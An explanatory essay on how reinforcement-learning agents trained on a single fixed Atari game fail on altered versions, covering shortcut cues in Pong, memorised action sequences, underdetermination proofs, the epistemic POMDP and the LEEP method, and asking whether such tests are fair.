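# Whether an agent trained on one fixed game can be fairly tested on altered versions of it

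## The dispute and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings, called the environment, and chooses an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. For more than a decade, researchers have measured much of the field's progress on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and agents now outscore people on many of them.

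An agent that has mastered a game often fails when somebody changes the game slightly, for instance by raising the paddle in a ball game or removing the enemies from a climbing game. Critics conclude that the agent never understood the game. Defenders answer that an agent trained on only one version had no way to learn which features matter, so the test is unfair.

### Training and scoring on the same game

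Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software built around an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a common interface to hundreds of games. The agent receives the screen, a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in a palette of 128 colours, and responds with one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The software reads the score and gives the agent any change in it as the reward. An episode is one playthrough, from the reset to the end of the game.

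To score a learning method on a game, Bellemare and colleagues let an agent play 5,000 episodes, switched learning off, and averaged its score over 500 more episodes of the same game. Researchers now usually count screen frames instead of episodes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) gives 200 million frames as the customary amount, about 38 days of continuous play. The rules, layout, colours and opponents are the same in training and in the final scoring.

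Bellemare and colleagues did separate training games from test games, but for another purpose. They tuned their methods' settings on five games and then applied the methods to 50 others, where each agent was still scored on the game it had learned. A good result under this procedure shows that a method can learn many games, but not whether any single agent could play a changed version of the game it learned.

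Another weakness of the early software was that the same actions always produced the same game. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent could earn high scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Their remedy, "sticky actions", repeats the agent's previous action at random moments, so that a memorised sequence soon stops matching what is happening in the game. This greatly lowered the scores of a program that relied on memorised sequences, while the two ordinary learning methods in their comparison did worse in only three games. Sticky actions make play less predictable, but the game still has one layout, one set of colours and one set of rules.

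### States, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model of such a game is the Markov decision process, which consists of five parts:

M = (S, A, T, R, p)

- S is the set of states. A state contains everything that determines how the game can continue. On the Atari it amounts, near enough, to the contents of the console's 128 bytes of working memory.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier.
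- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step.
- p(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s.

The agent normally receives an observation o rather than the state. On the Atari, o is the picture on the screen. A single picture omits part of the state, such as which way a ball is moving, so most agents receive the last few screens together.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes, and π(a | o) is the probability that it chooses action a on observing o. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. For an episode of H steps it is

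G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

Training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return. (In practice, most methods give later rewards less weight, which discourages an agent from putting off scoring.) This objective is defined without reference to paddles, balls or enemies, so two policies with the same expected return are equally good by this standard, even if one follows the ball and the other follows something that happens to move with the ball.

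### Contexts and the generalisation gap

To compare versions of a game, researchers add a context, c, to the Markov decision process, making it a contextual Markov decision process. The context is the set of parameters that determines which version the agent is playing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition in which the context stays constant during an episode but may change between episodes. Everything except the set of actions may depend on it, including the images, starting states, rules and rewards. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, c could be the colours and speeds of the cars.

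Let C₀ be the set of contexts in which the agent trains and C₁ the set in which it takes the test. J(π, C₀) and J(π, C₁) are the expected returns of policy π over each set. A zero-shot test measures J(π, C₁) with no further training allowed. The generalisation gap is the training return minus the test return:

Gap(π) = J(π, C₀) − J(π, C₁)

Benchmarks for studying generalisation supply many contexts. In Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. An agent trained on one Atari game has a training set of one context, C₀ = {c₀}, even after 200 million frames, because every frame comes from the same version of the game. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain that a limited set of training contexts is compatible with several environments, so at test time the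 agent must act without knowing which of them it is in.

The usual Atari score is measured with C₁ equal to C₀, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. A small gap can be misleading even when the test contexts are new. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy of random button presses will probably show a gap of zero, since it plays equally badly everywhere. The altered version may also be easier than the original, which can hide a failure to transfer.

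For example, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) altered Frostbite, a game of jumping across drifting blocks of ice, in *HackAtari* by making the ice stand still. Agents trained on the original game averaged 313 points on it and 265 on the still ice, a gap of 48. Agents trained directly on the still ice averaged 991, although scores varied widely between runs. The first group's average fell little when the game changed, but it was only about a quarter of the second group's. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent first by its return on the test versions, with the gap as a supplement.

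### The charge against the agents

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, the agent that made Atari famous as a test. Using only the screen and the score as input, the same learning method reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 games. The researchers wrote that agents in complex surroundings must learn to "generalize past experience to new situations". The narrow reading of this phrase matches classical reinforcement learning, where, as Kirk and colleagues explain, generalisation meant coping with unfamiliar states of the same environment, such as a pattern of bricks the agent had not met before. On a wider reading, a slightly changed game is also a new situation, and from 2017 on critics tested agents by that standard.

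*General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), from the AI company Vicarious, describes an agent trained on the company's own version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agent was trained with A3C, a newer method than the deep Q-network, and reached expert scores, but it failed when the researchers raised the paddle or added an extra wall. Their own object-based system, Schema Networks, still scored well on these variations. They concluded that "Deep RL wins the game but misses the point." They argued that the agent had learned a mapping from pixels to moves that fitted the statistics of a single version, and that an agent with a conceptual grasp of cause and effect should have had no trouble with the changes.

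The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a broader conclusion from the same experiment in *Deep Learning* (2018). A popular video had credited DeepMind's agent with realising that a tunnel through the wall is the best technique in Breakout. Marcus wrote that the system "has learned no such thing" and that it had no concept of a tunnel or a wall, only responses that worked in a narrow range of practised circumstances. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, made four kinds of change to Breakout that they considered unimportant to a human player. Their agent scored over 400 points on the original game, but its skill did not carry over to the altered versions, even with further training on them.

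Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) make the charge more cautiously in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that scoring an agent on its training game tests "repetition", meaning whether the agent does well in the states to which its own policy leads. They rank this as the weakest kind of generalisation. They also examined valid game states that cannot be reached by playing from the normal start. In Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. When the researchers filled in one line in advance, which put the player slightly closer to finishing the level, the trained agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its previous level. They concluded only that claims about what such agents represent need better evidence than high scores. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* similarly criticises the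 usual method, comparing it to testing on the training set in other branches of machine learning.

The charge is still made today. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with human players on altered games and quotes Mnih and colleagues in its criticism of current agents.

Agents sometimes succeed on altered games, though. *Toybox* (2019) reports that a Breakout agent could score when the ball started at angles the agent may never have seen in training, but failed when the ball travelled horizontally.

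### How researchers alter the games

Atari games come as machine code without the source, so a researcher cannot easily change a rule. Many games did come with switches for mode and difficulty, which Machado and colleagues made available in the 2018 version of the Arcade Learning Environment, but these settings are limited to the variations the original designers included.

HackAtari, the software behind the Frostbite example, alters games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same value into all of them makes the cars drive in step. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle twice, in cells 21 and 50, but the game restores cell 50 at the next step, so only a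 change to cell 21 has any effect. To create a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball, HackAtari tracks the ball from step to step and keeps writing the paddle's old position back into memory while the ball travels towards the agent.

Such changes can apply at every step, only at the reset, or to the reward the agent receives. Delfosse and colleagues group them by use: new colours, new dynamics or layouts, simpler versions for teaching one skill at a time, and new rewards. The 2024 release had 50 variations on 16 games. By the 2025 comparison with human players, the collection had more than 220 variations on more than 33 games.

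Editing a game's memory can change only what is stored there, so in Kangaroo it can remove the monkeys but not move the ladders. The alternative is to rewrite the game from scratch. Witty and colleagues did so for Amidar, and *Toybox* did so for tests that had to resume play from an arbitrary modified state, which the Arcade Learning Environment did not then allow. In the largest such effort, *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rebuilt more than 45 games in JAX, a programming library that runs them on graphics processors. A few lines of code can now move the ladders, replace the images or turn a bonus into a penalty, and an agent can complete 100 million steps of training from the screen in under an hour. Delfosse and colleagues ask researchers to report, for each alteration, the return on the base game, the return on the modified game and the change between the two.

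A rewritten game may still differ slightly from the original in timing or collisions. Delfosse and colleagues warn that these differences are enough to disrupt the play of an agent trained on the emulator, so both training and testing have to take place within JAXtari. They also concede that some modifications make poor tests, because they change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy so much that the comparison becomes ambiguous.

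### The reply in numbered form

Defenders of the agents can accept every one of these scores. Their quarrel is with the inference from the scores to a defect in the agent, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The data from one fixed game fit many policies, which do equally well in training and differ on altered versions.
2. The agent found one of the best of these policies, as measured by the return.
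3. Nothing in its observations or rewards indicated which features would matter later.
4. A learner is not at fault for failing to act on information that it never had.
5. Therefore the agent's failure on an altered version is no fault, and a test that counts it as one is unfair.

Some of this is undisputed. Kirk and colleagues observe that it is easy to design collections of versions in which nobody could generalise to the new ones without strong knowledge of them. Witty and colleagues do not expect an agent to cope with random arrangements of pixels, and they treat changes to a game's transition rules as a separate problem, transfer learning.

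Premise 1 depends on how much a single game leaves open and whether training on many versions would settle it. Premise 2 assumes that the agent's only task was to maximise the return, so it matters whether a rational learner would rely on a cue merely because it has worked so far.

Premise 3 is true of the data, but learners don't rely on data alone. Human players bring knowledge to games they have never seen, and designers build assumptions into every agent. Defenders can reply that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner beats another on average over all possible problems. The strength of that reply depends on whether the theorems apply to altered Atari games. Premise 4 is a principle of fairness that affects which alterations a tester may choose.

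Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is about fault, whereas Vicarious and Marcus made a claim about understanding. An agent could lack the concept of a wall without being at fault for lacking it.

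## Why one game cannot show an agent which features matter

The defenders' first premise describes underdetermination, in which several policies do equally well in training but differ elsewhere, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over another. Some features of Atari games fit this description exactly. Pong, which has been closely studied, fits it only approximately, which affects how much the premise can support.

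### Two ways to play Pong

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The agent moves a paddle up and down on the right of the screen, the game's built-in opponent does the same on the left, and each side scores when the other misses the ball. The first to 21 points wins. The return is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it lies between −21 and 21.

The opponent's paddle always moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so it stays at nearly the same height as the ball, even while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent can therefore return a shot by moving its own paddle to the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. The position of the opponent's paddle is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training, but only because of a regularity that an alteration can break.

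Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found this shortcut while building agents whose decisions a person can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). Each agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances, and picks an action with a decision tree, which is a series of simple tests on those numbers. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked closely at the opponent, that it follows the ball with a small delay. They add that the ball flickers on the Atari screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

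The researchers compared three agents on ordinary Pong, where random play scores −20.7. A neural network that played from the screen averaged 16.4 points. A readable agent that received every object as input averaged 17.2, and a second readable agent, whose input left out the opponent, averaged 17.5. The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The network and the first readable agent dropped to the level of random play, but the agent that had never received the opponent's position could play both versions.

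For the readable agent, the decision tree is direct evidence of what went wrong. The evidence about the network is weaker, because the opponent's paddle had been on the screen throughout its training, and a picture without it might upset a network for other reasons. (Heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the network had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made its play look sensible.)

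LazyEnemy, the version of Pong in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, avoids this problem by keeping everything visible. In the 2025 version of HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues read the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory to tell when the ball is approaching the agent, and freeze the opponent's paddle during that time. The paddle therefore stays at the height where it hit the ball, and an agent that copies its position will wait in the wrong place whenever the ball travels at an angle.

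Delfosse and colleagues tested agents from six training methods on this version, along with an agent that saw only the moving objects, with the background masked out. All had trained only on ordinary Pong. The scores are averages over the middle half of 30 episodes.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
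| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO with masked background | 18 | 12 |

The two agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reached the same score on the training game, but their scores on LazyEnemy were 27 points apart. Nobody could have predicted this gap from their training scores. LazyEnemy is not especially hard to win. In the 2024 *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on it, and they averaged 18.1 points, while agents trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 on that game to −12.6 on LazyEnemy.

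HackAtari offers other ways to separate the two cues. Its list of available changes, *Modifications*, includes adding random movements to the opponent. It also includes making the opponent move in parallel with the agent's paddle, so that an agent copying the opponent would only be copying its own movements.

### Why training scores cannot separate some policies

The general result behind the defenders' premise is easy to prove. Take two policies, π and π′, and the training game c₀. Suppose that π′ chooses exactly as π does on every observation that π meets in this game. Both policies begin from the same starting states. They choose alike on the first observation, so the game moves to the same next states with the same probabilities. They choose alike there as well, and so on until the end of the episode. Every possible course of play is therefore equally likely under both policies, and

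J(π, {c₀}) = J(π′, {c₀})

The same holds for any other measurement of the two policies playing the training game, such as episode length or the number of balls returned. Playing more episodes does not help, because the estimates of two equal numbers only become more precise.

We can count such policies in a toy version of Pong. The agent receives only two cues: whether the ball is above or below its paddle, and whether the opponent is above or below its paddle. It can move up, move down or stay. The opponent keeps up with the ball perfectly, so the two cues always agree, and only two of the four combinations ever occur.

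| Ball | Opponent | Occurs in training | Policy that reads the ball | Policy that reads the opponent | Policy that waits when the cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | above | yes | up | up | up |
| below | below | yes | down | down | down |
| above | below | no | up | down | stay |
| below | above | no | down | up | stay |

A deterministic policy always takes the same action on the same observation, so it assigns one of three actions to each of four combinations. There are 3⁴ = 81 such policies. The training game determines the best action in the first two rows, but any action will do in the other two, which leaves 3² = 9 policies that behave identically in training. The table shows three of them. In an altered version where the cues disagree, the policy that uses the ball is always right and the one that uses the opponent is always wrong.

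More generally, if there are N possible observations, of which a policy meets R in training, and A actions, then

number of deterministic policies identical in training = A^(N − R)

The formula contains no term for the amount of training, so an agent can see the same R observations a million times each without ruling out any of these policies. On the Atari, which has 18 actions, each possible screen that never appears multiplies the number of policies by 18. If policies may also choose actions at random, there are infinitely many.

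The count proves that the training score cannot distinguish between the nine policies. Some of them may still be more likely than others to result from training, since a learning method may favour them for reasons unrelated to the score.

### When the cues really are inseparable

The defenders' reply conflates three situations. Two cues may always occur together in the training game, however anybody plays it. One may occur without the other, but only in parts of the game that the agent no longer visits. Or one may regularly occur without the other, even though the two are highly correlated.

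In Boxing, the agent controls one of two boxers, and its boxer has the same colour in every episode. "The boxer that I control" and "the boxer of this colour" therefore always pick out the same figure, and an agent cannot learn which description matters, no matter how it plays or how much it explores. When Delfosse and colleagues turned the agent's boxer red, the scores of agents from all six methods fell from between 77 and 99 to between −7 and −1. Similarly, the height of the paddle in Breakout never changes in the original game, so nothing in training distinguishes a rule about the paddle from a rule about one particular row of the screen. For features like these, the first premise is strictly true.

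In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top of the screen, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. She earns points for reaching the joey and for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues report that punching earns more. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight, and the researchers' unguided agents achieved fairly high scores without completing the level. Once an agent settles into this behavior, all its points come from monkeys. It could learn from the same fixed game that reaching the joey also earns points, but it doesn't visit the states where that happens.

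This happens easily because, as the proof above shows, any policy that agrees with π on everything π encounters gets the same score. An agent that settles into a routine encounters less, so more policies share its score. If the agent in the toy game stopped encountering one of its two combinations, 3³ = 27 policies would fit its experience instead of nine. Some methods make this worse by discarding old experience. PPO learns only from recent play, so what the agent saw before it learned to play well soon drops out of training.

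With the monkeys and coconuts removed, nothing stops the kangaroo from climbing. In the tests by Delfosse and colleagues, the six methods' agents scored 81 points or less on this version, compared with averages of 6,244 to 14,269 on the original. In the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents scored 0, which Delfosse and colleagues attribute to the agents never having observed a reward for reaching the end of the level. But PPO agents trained directly on the safe version also scored 0, so they failed to find the points at the top even with no monkeys to punch. That is a failure of exploration. The defenders' third premise is that nothing in the agent's observations or rewards indicated what would matter, and this is true here only because of where the agent chose to go. Defenders can still answer that the agent had no reason to go elsewhere if fighting earned more points.

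### How far apart the cues are in Pong

In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle often differ, though usually not by much. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, was 99.6%. A paddle that always trailed the moving ball by the same few pixels could also produce a figure close to 100%, so the result does not mean that the heights were equal 99.6% of the time.

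The figure probably also overstates the link for a skilled agent. A random player rarely scores, but a trained agent scores often, and each time it does, the ball passes above or below the opponent's paddle. An agent that wins 21 to 4, for a return of 17, has seen the ball and the paddle at different heights at least 21 times in one game. So the data from ordinary Pong do contain evidence that the ball and the opponent are separate objects that can be in different places.

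This evidence has little effect on the score, however. When the opponent misses, the ball is on the far side of the screen, and the position of the agent's paddle hardly matters. When the ball approaches the agent, the opponent has just hit it and is following it closely. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high, so a small error often does no harm. Precision matters more for winning points because, as Delfosse and colleagues explain, a shot steep enough to beat the opponent has to come off the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle. An agent that reads the ball might therefore have a slight advantage.

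If so, it was too small to see in their results. The readable agent that could use the opponent's position scored 17.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the one that could not scored 17.5, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The comparison is not clean, because the researchers had also removed some other information from the second agent's input. If the true difference is 0.3 points and scores vary by about 3 points from one episode to the next, it would take about 800 episodes with each agent for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

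The mathematics for policies that nearly agree is also weaker than for policies that agree completely. Let δ be the probability that an episode played by π includes at least one observation on which π′ would act differently. With probability 1 − δ the two policies play the whole episode identically, so their expected returns can differ by no more than δ times the full range of possible returns:

|J(π, {c₀}) − J(π′, {c₀})| ≤ δ (G_max − G_min)

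In Pong the range is 42 points. If the policies disagreed in only one episode out of a hundred, their average scores would be within 0.42 points of each other. But a policy that relies on the ball and one that relies on the opponent will probably move slightly differently in almost every episode. Then δ is close to 1, and the formula allows the scores to differ by almost the full 42 points. The scores are in fact nearly equal because small errors have little effect in Pong, but researchers know this only from measuring them, whereas in Boxing the two descriptions of the boxer must logically lead to equal scores.

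So only the cues in Boxing are strictly underdetermined. The Pong training data contained information about the difference between the ball and the opponent, so a defender of the Pong agents has to argue that using it would have brought almost no extra reward. That leaves open whether a sensible learner would have used it anyway.

### Playing without looking at the screen

Underdetermination is at its most extreme in a fully deterministic game, as nearly every game was in the original Arcade Learning Environment: each episode began in the same state, and everything that followed depended on the agent's actions alone. Any deterministic policy therefore produces one fixed sequence of actions,

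a₁, a₂, …, a_H

and a program that merely replays the list will earn the same return as the policy that generated it. Training on such a game cannot show that the ball matters more than the opponent. It cannot even show that the screen matters.

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called the Brute that takes advantage of this. It works as follows:

1. It treats the whole history of the episode so far, every action and every screen, as the current state. Because the actions determine the screens, this amounts to a list of the actions taken.
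2. It stores the histories it has tried as a tree. Each branching point records which actions the program has tried there, what happened next and what reward followed. In a deterministic game, one trial of an action is enough to know its result for good.
3. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to calculate the best return available from each point.
4. It replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.

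The Brute does not represent objects, and it cannot apply what it learned from one screen to a nearly identical one. Machado and colleagues still found that it beat the deep Q-network on two of five games after 50 million frames. They also cite an earlier comparison, under a different procedure, in which the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

With sticky actions, the remedy already mentioned, the game repeats the previous action at each step with probability ς, normally set to 0.25, and carries out the new one with probability 1 − ς. Each change of action in a memorised plan thus has a 75% chance of happening on time. A plan with ten changes has a chance of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of running exactly as memorised, and a plan with twenty changes about 0.3%. Machado and colleagues obtained these average scores:

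| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | Deep Q-network, deterministic | Deep Q-network, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Random starting points are a weaker remedy. A common method is to make the agent wait a random number of steps before it begins, but the game is deterministic after that. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, since they can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway, waiting has no effect.

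Some ordinary agents do seem to rely on determinism, although the deep Q-network's losses in the table are small. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both the deep Q-network and a stronger successor called Rainbow, though Rainbow stays ahead. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball and the opponent while setting up this shot, and the researchers concluded that it was probably exploiting the game's predictability.

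An agent with a memory can play a game without using the screen at all. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted trained networks into small machines with a limited number of internal states, so that people could inspect their strategies. The policies for Bowling and Freeway did not use the screen. In Bowling, the policy went through an opening series of actions and then repeated a loop, and in Freeway it pressed "up" at every step. The policies for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing did use the screen. A follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), found that every policy it analysed on deterministic Atari games amounted to a fixed series of actions, which surprised the researchers.

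In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues found that an agent learned a static game faster without visual input. If nothing in a game moves or changes on its own, the player's past moves determine everything the screen could show, and an agent that receives the picture must also learn to interpret it.

Sticky actions do not rule out all of these policies. An agent that always presses "up" is unaffected, because repeating its previous action changes nothing. In games with some randomness, the 2020 follow-up found that the networks went through largely different sequences of internal states from one episode to the next. The researchers suggest the networks may have stored a great many fixed patterns instead of one general strategy.

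Sticky actions don't help an agent tell the ball from the opponent either. They randomly repeat the agent's actions, which disturbs its own movements, but the opponent follows the ball exactly as before. The PPO agents that failed on altered Pong had trained with sticky actions at the usual 25% probability.

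## Whether relying on a shortcut is rational

The defenders' second premise is that the agent found one of the best policies as measured by the return. They infer that it responded rationally to its data, which can mean two things. A policy is rational for the training game if no other policy has a higher expected return there. It is rational across possible games if it has the highest expected return averaged over all the games the agent might still face, weighted by their probability given the training data.

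A Pong agent that copies the opponent's paddle is close to rational for the training game, as its scores show. An agent that follows the ball is too, so the training return gives no reason to prefer either policy. Their average returns over possible games could give one. Anyone who calls the shortcut rational by that measure needs to show that following the ball does not have the higher average.

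### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues give a mathematical model of rationality across possible games. It is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which means that the agent cannot observe everything that affects what happens next. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part is something the agent failed to learn in training. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a prior P(M) gives a probability to each environment M that the agent might face.
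2. Training supplies data D. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M | D), which drops the environments that conflict with D. Environments that fit D equally well keep the same relative probabilities they had in the prior.
3. Each test episode begins with a random draw of one environment from the posterior. This environment stays the same until the episode ends.
4. The agent observes the state as usual but not which environment it is in, although events during the episode may give it clues.
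5. The policy's score is its average return over such episodes.

Proposition 5.1 connects this score to real tests. If the true environment comes from the prior P(M), and D is evidence from that environment, then for every policy π

J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time. They are equal because steps 3 to 5 compute this average. So the best policy in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return. But the proposition depends on its first condition. If the prior assigns badly wrong probabilities to the environments, the policy that is best under that prior may do poorly in the real test.

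Applying the model to a single Atari game takes some care, because the data from ordinary Pong rule out LazyEnemy, the version in which the opponent stands still, as the game the agent has been playing. A learner that is certain the game will never change has no reason to prepare for LazyEnemy, and the two kinds of rationality are then nearly the same. Preparing makes sense only if the learner gives some probability to playing in another context later. Ghosh and colleagues assume that it does, since their agents train on a sample of contexts and are tested on the full range. An agent trained on one game has never played in a second context, so its expectations about other contexts must come from its prior or from inferences about how the first one works.

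### When the best training policy is the wrong choice

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% correctly, peeking is better.

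Peeking is suboptimal in every training zoo, but it may be the best policy for new ones. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest average return across the possible environments may likewise take actions that are not the best in any of them. They also prove that a policy can be optimal in many of these environments and still have a very low average return. If one policy is optimal in all of them, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in.

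They also ran an experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In each episode the agent saw one picture and guessed its label until it was correct, losing a point for each wrong guess. A deep Q-network learned to give each picture one label. When that label was wrong for a test picture, the agent repeated it at every step. The researchers compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both variants did better than the original on the test pictures.

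Suppose the data leave two possible labels for a picture, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that tries the more likely label first and then the other makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always repeats the more likely label never succeeds in one case out of five. For an agent without memory, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy is to choose labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities. Here the agent would choose the more likely label two thirds of the time and make 0.8 wrong guesses on average. So a rational learner that is unsure which possibility is true will often plan to find out during the test. Standard training methods don't produce such plans, because there is nothing left to find out in the training game.

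### LEEP and its results

Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for games played from the screen, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). LEEP draws several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, and uses PPO to train a separate policy on each. Their experiments used four policies. LEEP penalizes each policy for straying far from a combined policy, which gives every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, rescaled to sum to 1. The combined policy acts more randomly where the four disagree.

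Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with large gaps between training and test scores. It beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, extended the comparison to all 16 Procgen games. These are some of their average scores after 25 million steps on 200 training levels:

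| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | LEEP, training levels | LEEP, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

LEEP scored higher than PPO on the new levels of only three games: Maze, Heist and BigFish. In Miner and StarPilot it did almost as badly on the levels it had trained on as on new ones, so caution in unfamiliar levels can't fully explain its poor scores; it had failed to learn to play those games well. Longer training helped in some cases. After 50 million steps LEEP led PPO in Dodgeball, by 4.58 to 3.71, but in Miner it still scored only 0.8 to PPO's 8.76.

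LEEP cannot help an agent that trains on one fixed game. With only one context to select from, all four policies would train on identical Pong. Their random starting values might still make them differ, but nothing in the procedure would represent the possibility that the opponent behaves differently.

### A calculation for two Pong policies

The following numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured the probabilities involved. Let q₁ be the chance that the opponent's position stops being a good cue in the test, and q₂ the chance that the ball's position does. Suppose that a policy wins 21–0 when its cue works and loses 0–21 when it fails. The expected returns are

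Following the ball: 21(1 − q₂) − 21q₂ = 21 − 42q₂

Following the opponent: 21(1 − q₁) − 21q₁ = 21 − 42q₁

With q₁ = 0.10 and q₂ = 0.02, following the ball has an expected return of 20.16 and following the opponent has 16.8. The difference is 42(q₁ − q₂), so following the ball is better whenever q₁ exceeds q₂, however small both chances are and whether or not the two cues tend to fail together. If q₁ and q₂ are equal, the policies remain tied, and if the ball is the less reliable cue, following the opponent is better.

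The training scores need not be exactly equal either. Suppose copying the opponent earned one extra point in ordinary Pong. The ball would still be the better cue if q₁ exceeded q₂ by a little over two percentage points.

A policy with memory can do better than one that relies on either cue alone. Suppose it starts by following the ball and switches to following the opponent after conceding three points. If the two cues fail independently, with the same probabilities as before, its expected return is about 20.86. By switching, even a learner that was wrong about which cue was safer could recover, whereas a policy tied to one cue keeps losing points until the game ends if that cue fails.

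### What the training game reveals about the ball

Defenders can accept this arithmetic and ask why a learner should think that q₁ is greater than q₂. One answer, which they draw from the no-free-lunch theorems, is that no prior is better than another. But the training data may give the learner a reason, because they record how each event leads to the next as well as actions and final scores.

In Pong the score changes only when the ball gets past a paddle, which an agent sees many times in training. The agent has also, in effect, run experiments by moving its own paddle. The ball bounced back when the paddle was in its path, and otherwise the agent lost a point. While the ball is approaching, the opponent's position no longer affects whether the agent returns it. A careful learner could in principle check this in the training data, because the opponent's paddle and the ball are not always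 at the same height.

The opponent's position is therefore useful only because it indicates where the ball is. Copying the opponent depends on two regularities: the opponent has to stay level with the ball, and meeting the ball has to prevent a loss. Following the ball depends only on the second. Both policies would fail if a new rule made the ball pass through paddles, but only copying would fail if the opponent stood still. Almost any rule change that defeats following the ball also defeats copying, but not the other way round, so q₁ should be larger than q₂. For example, if each regularity had an independent 2% chance of breaking, q₂ would be 2% and q₁ about 4%.

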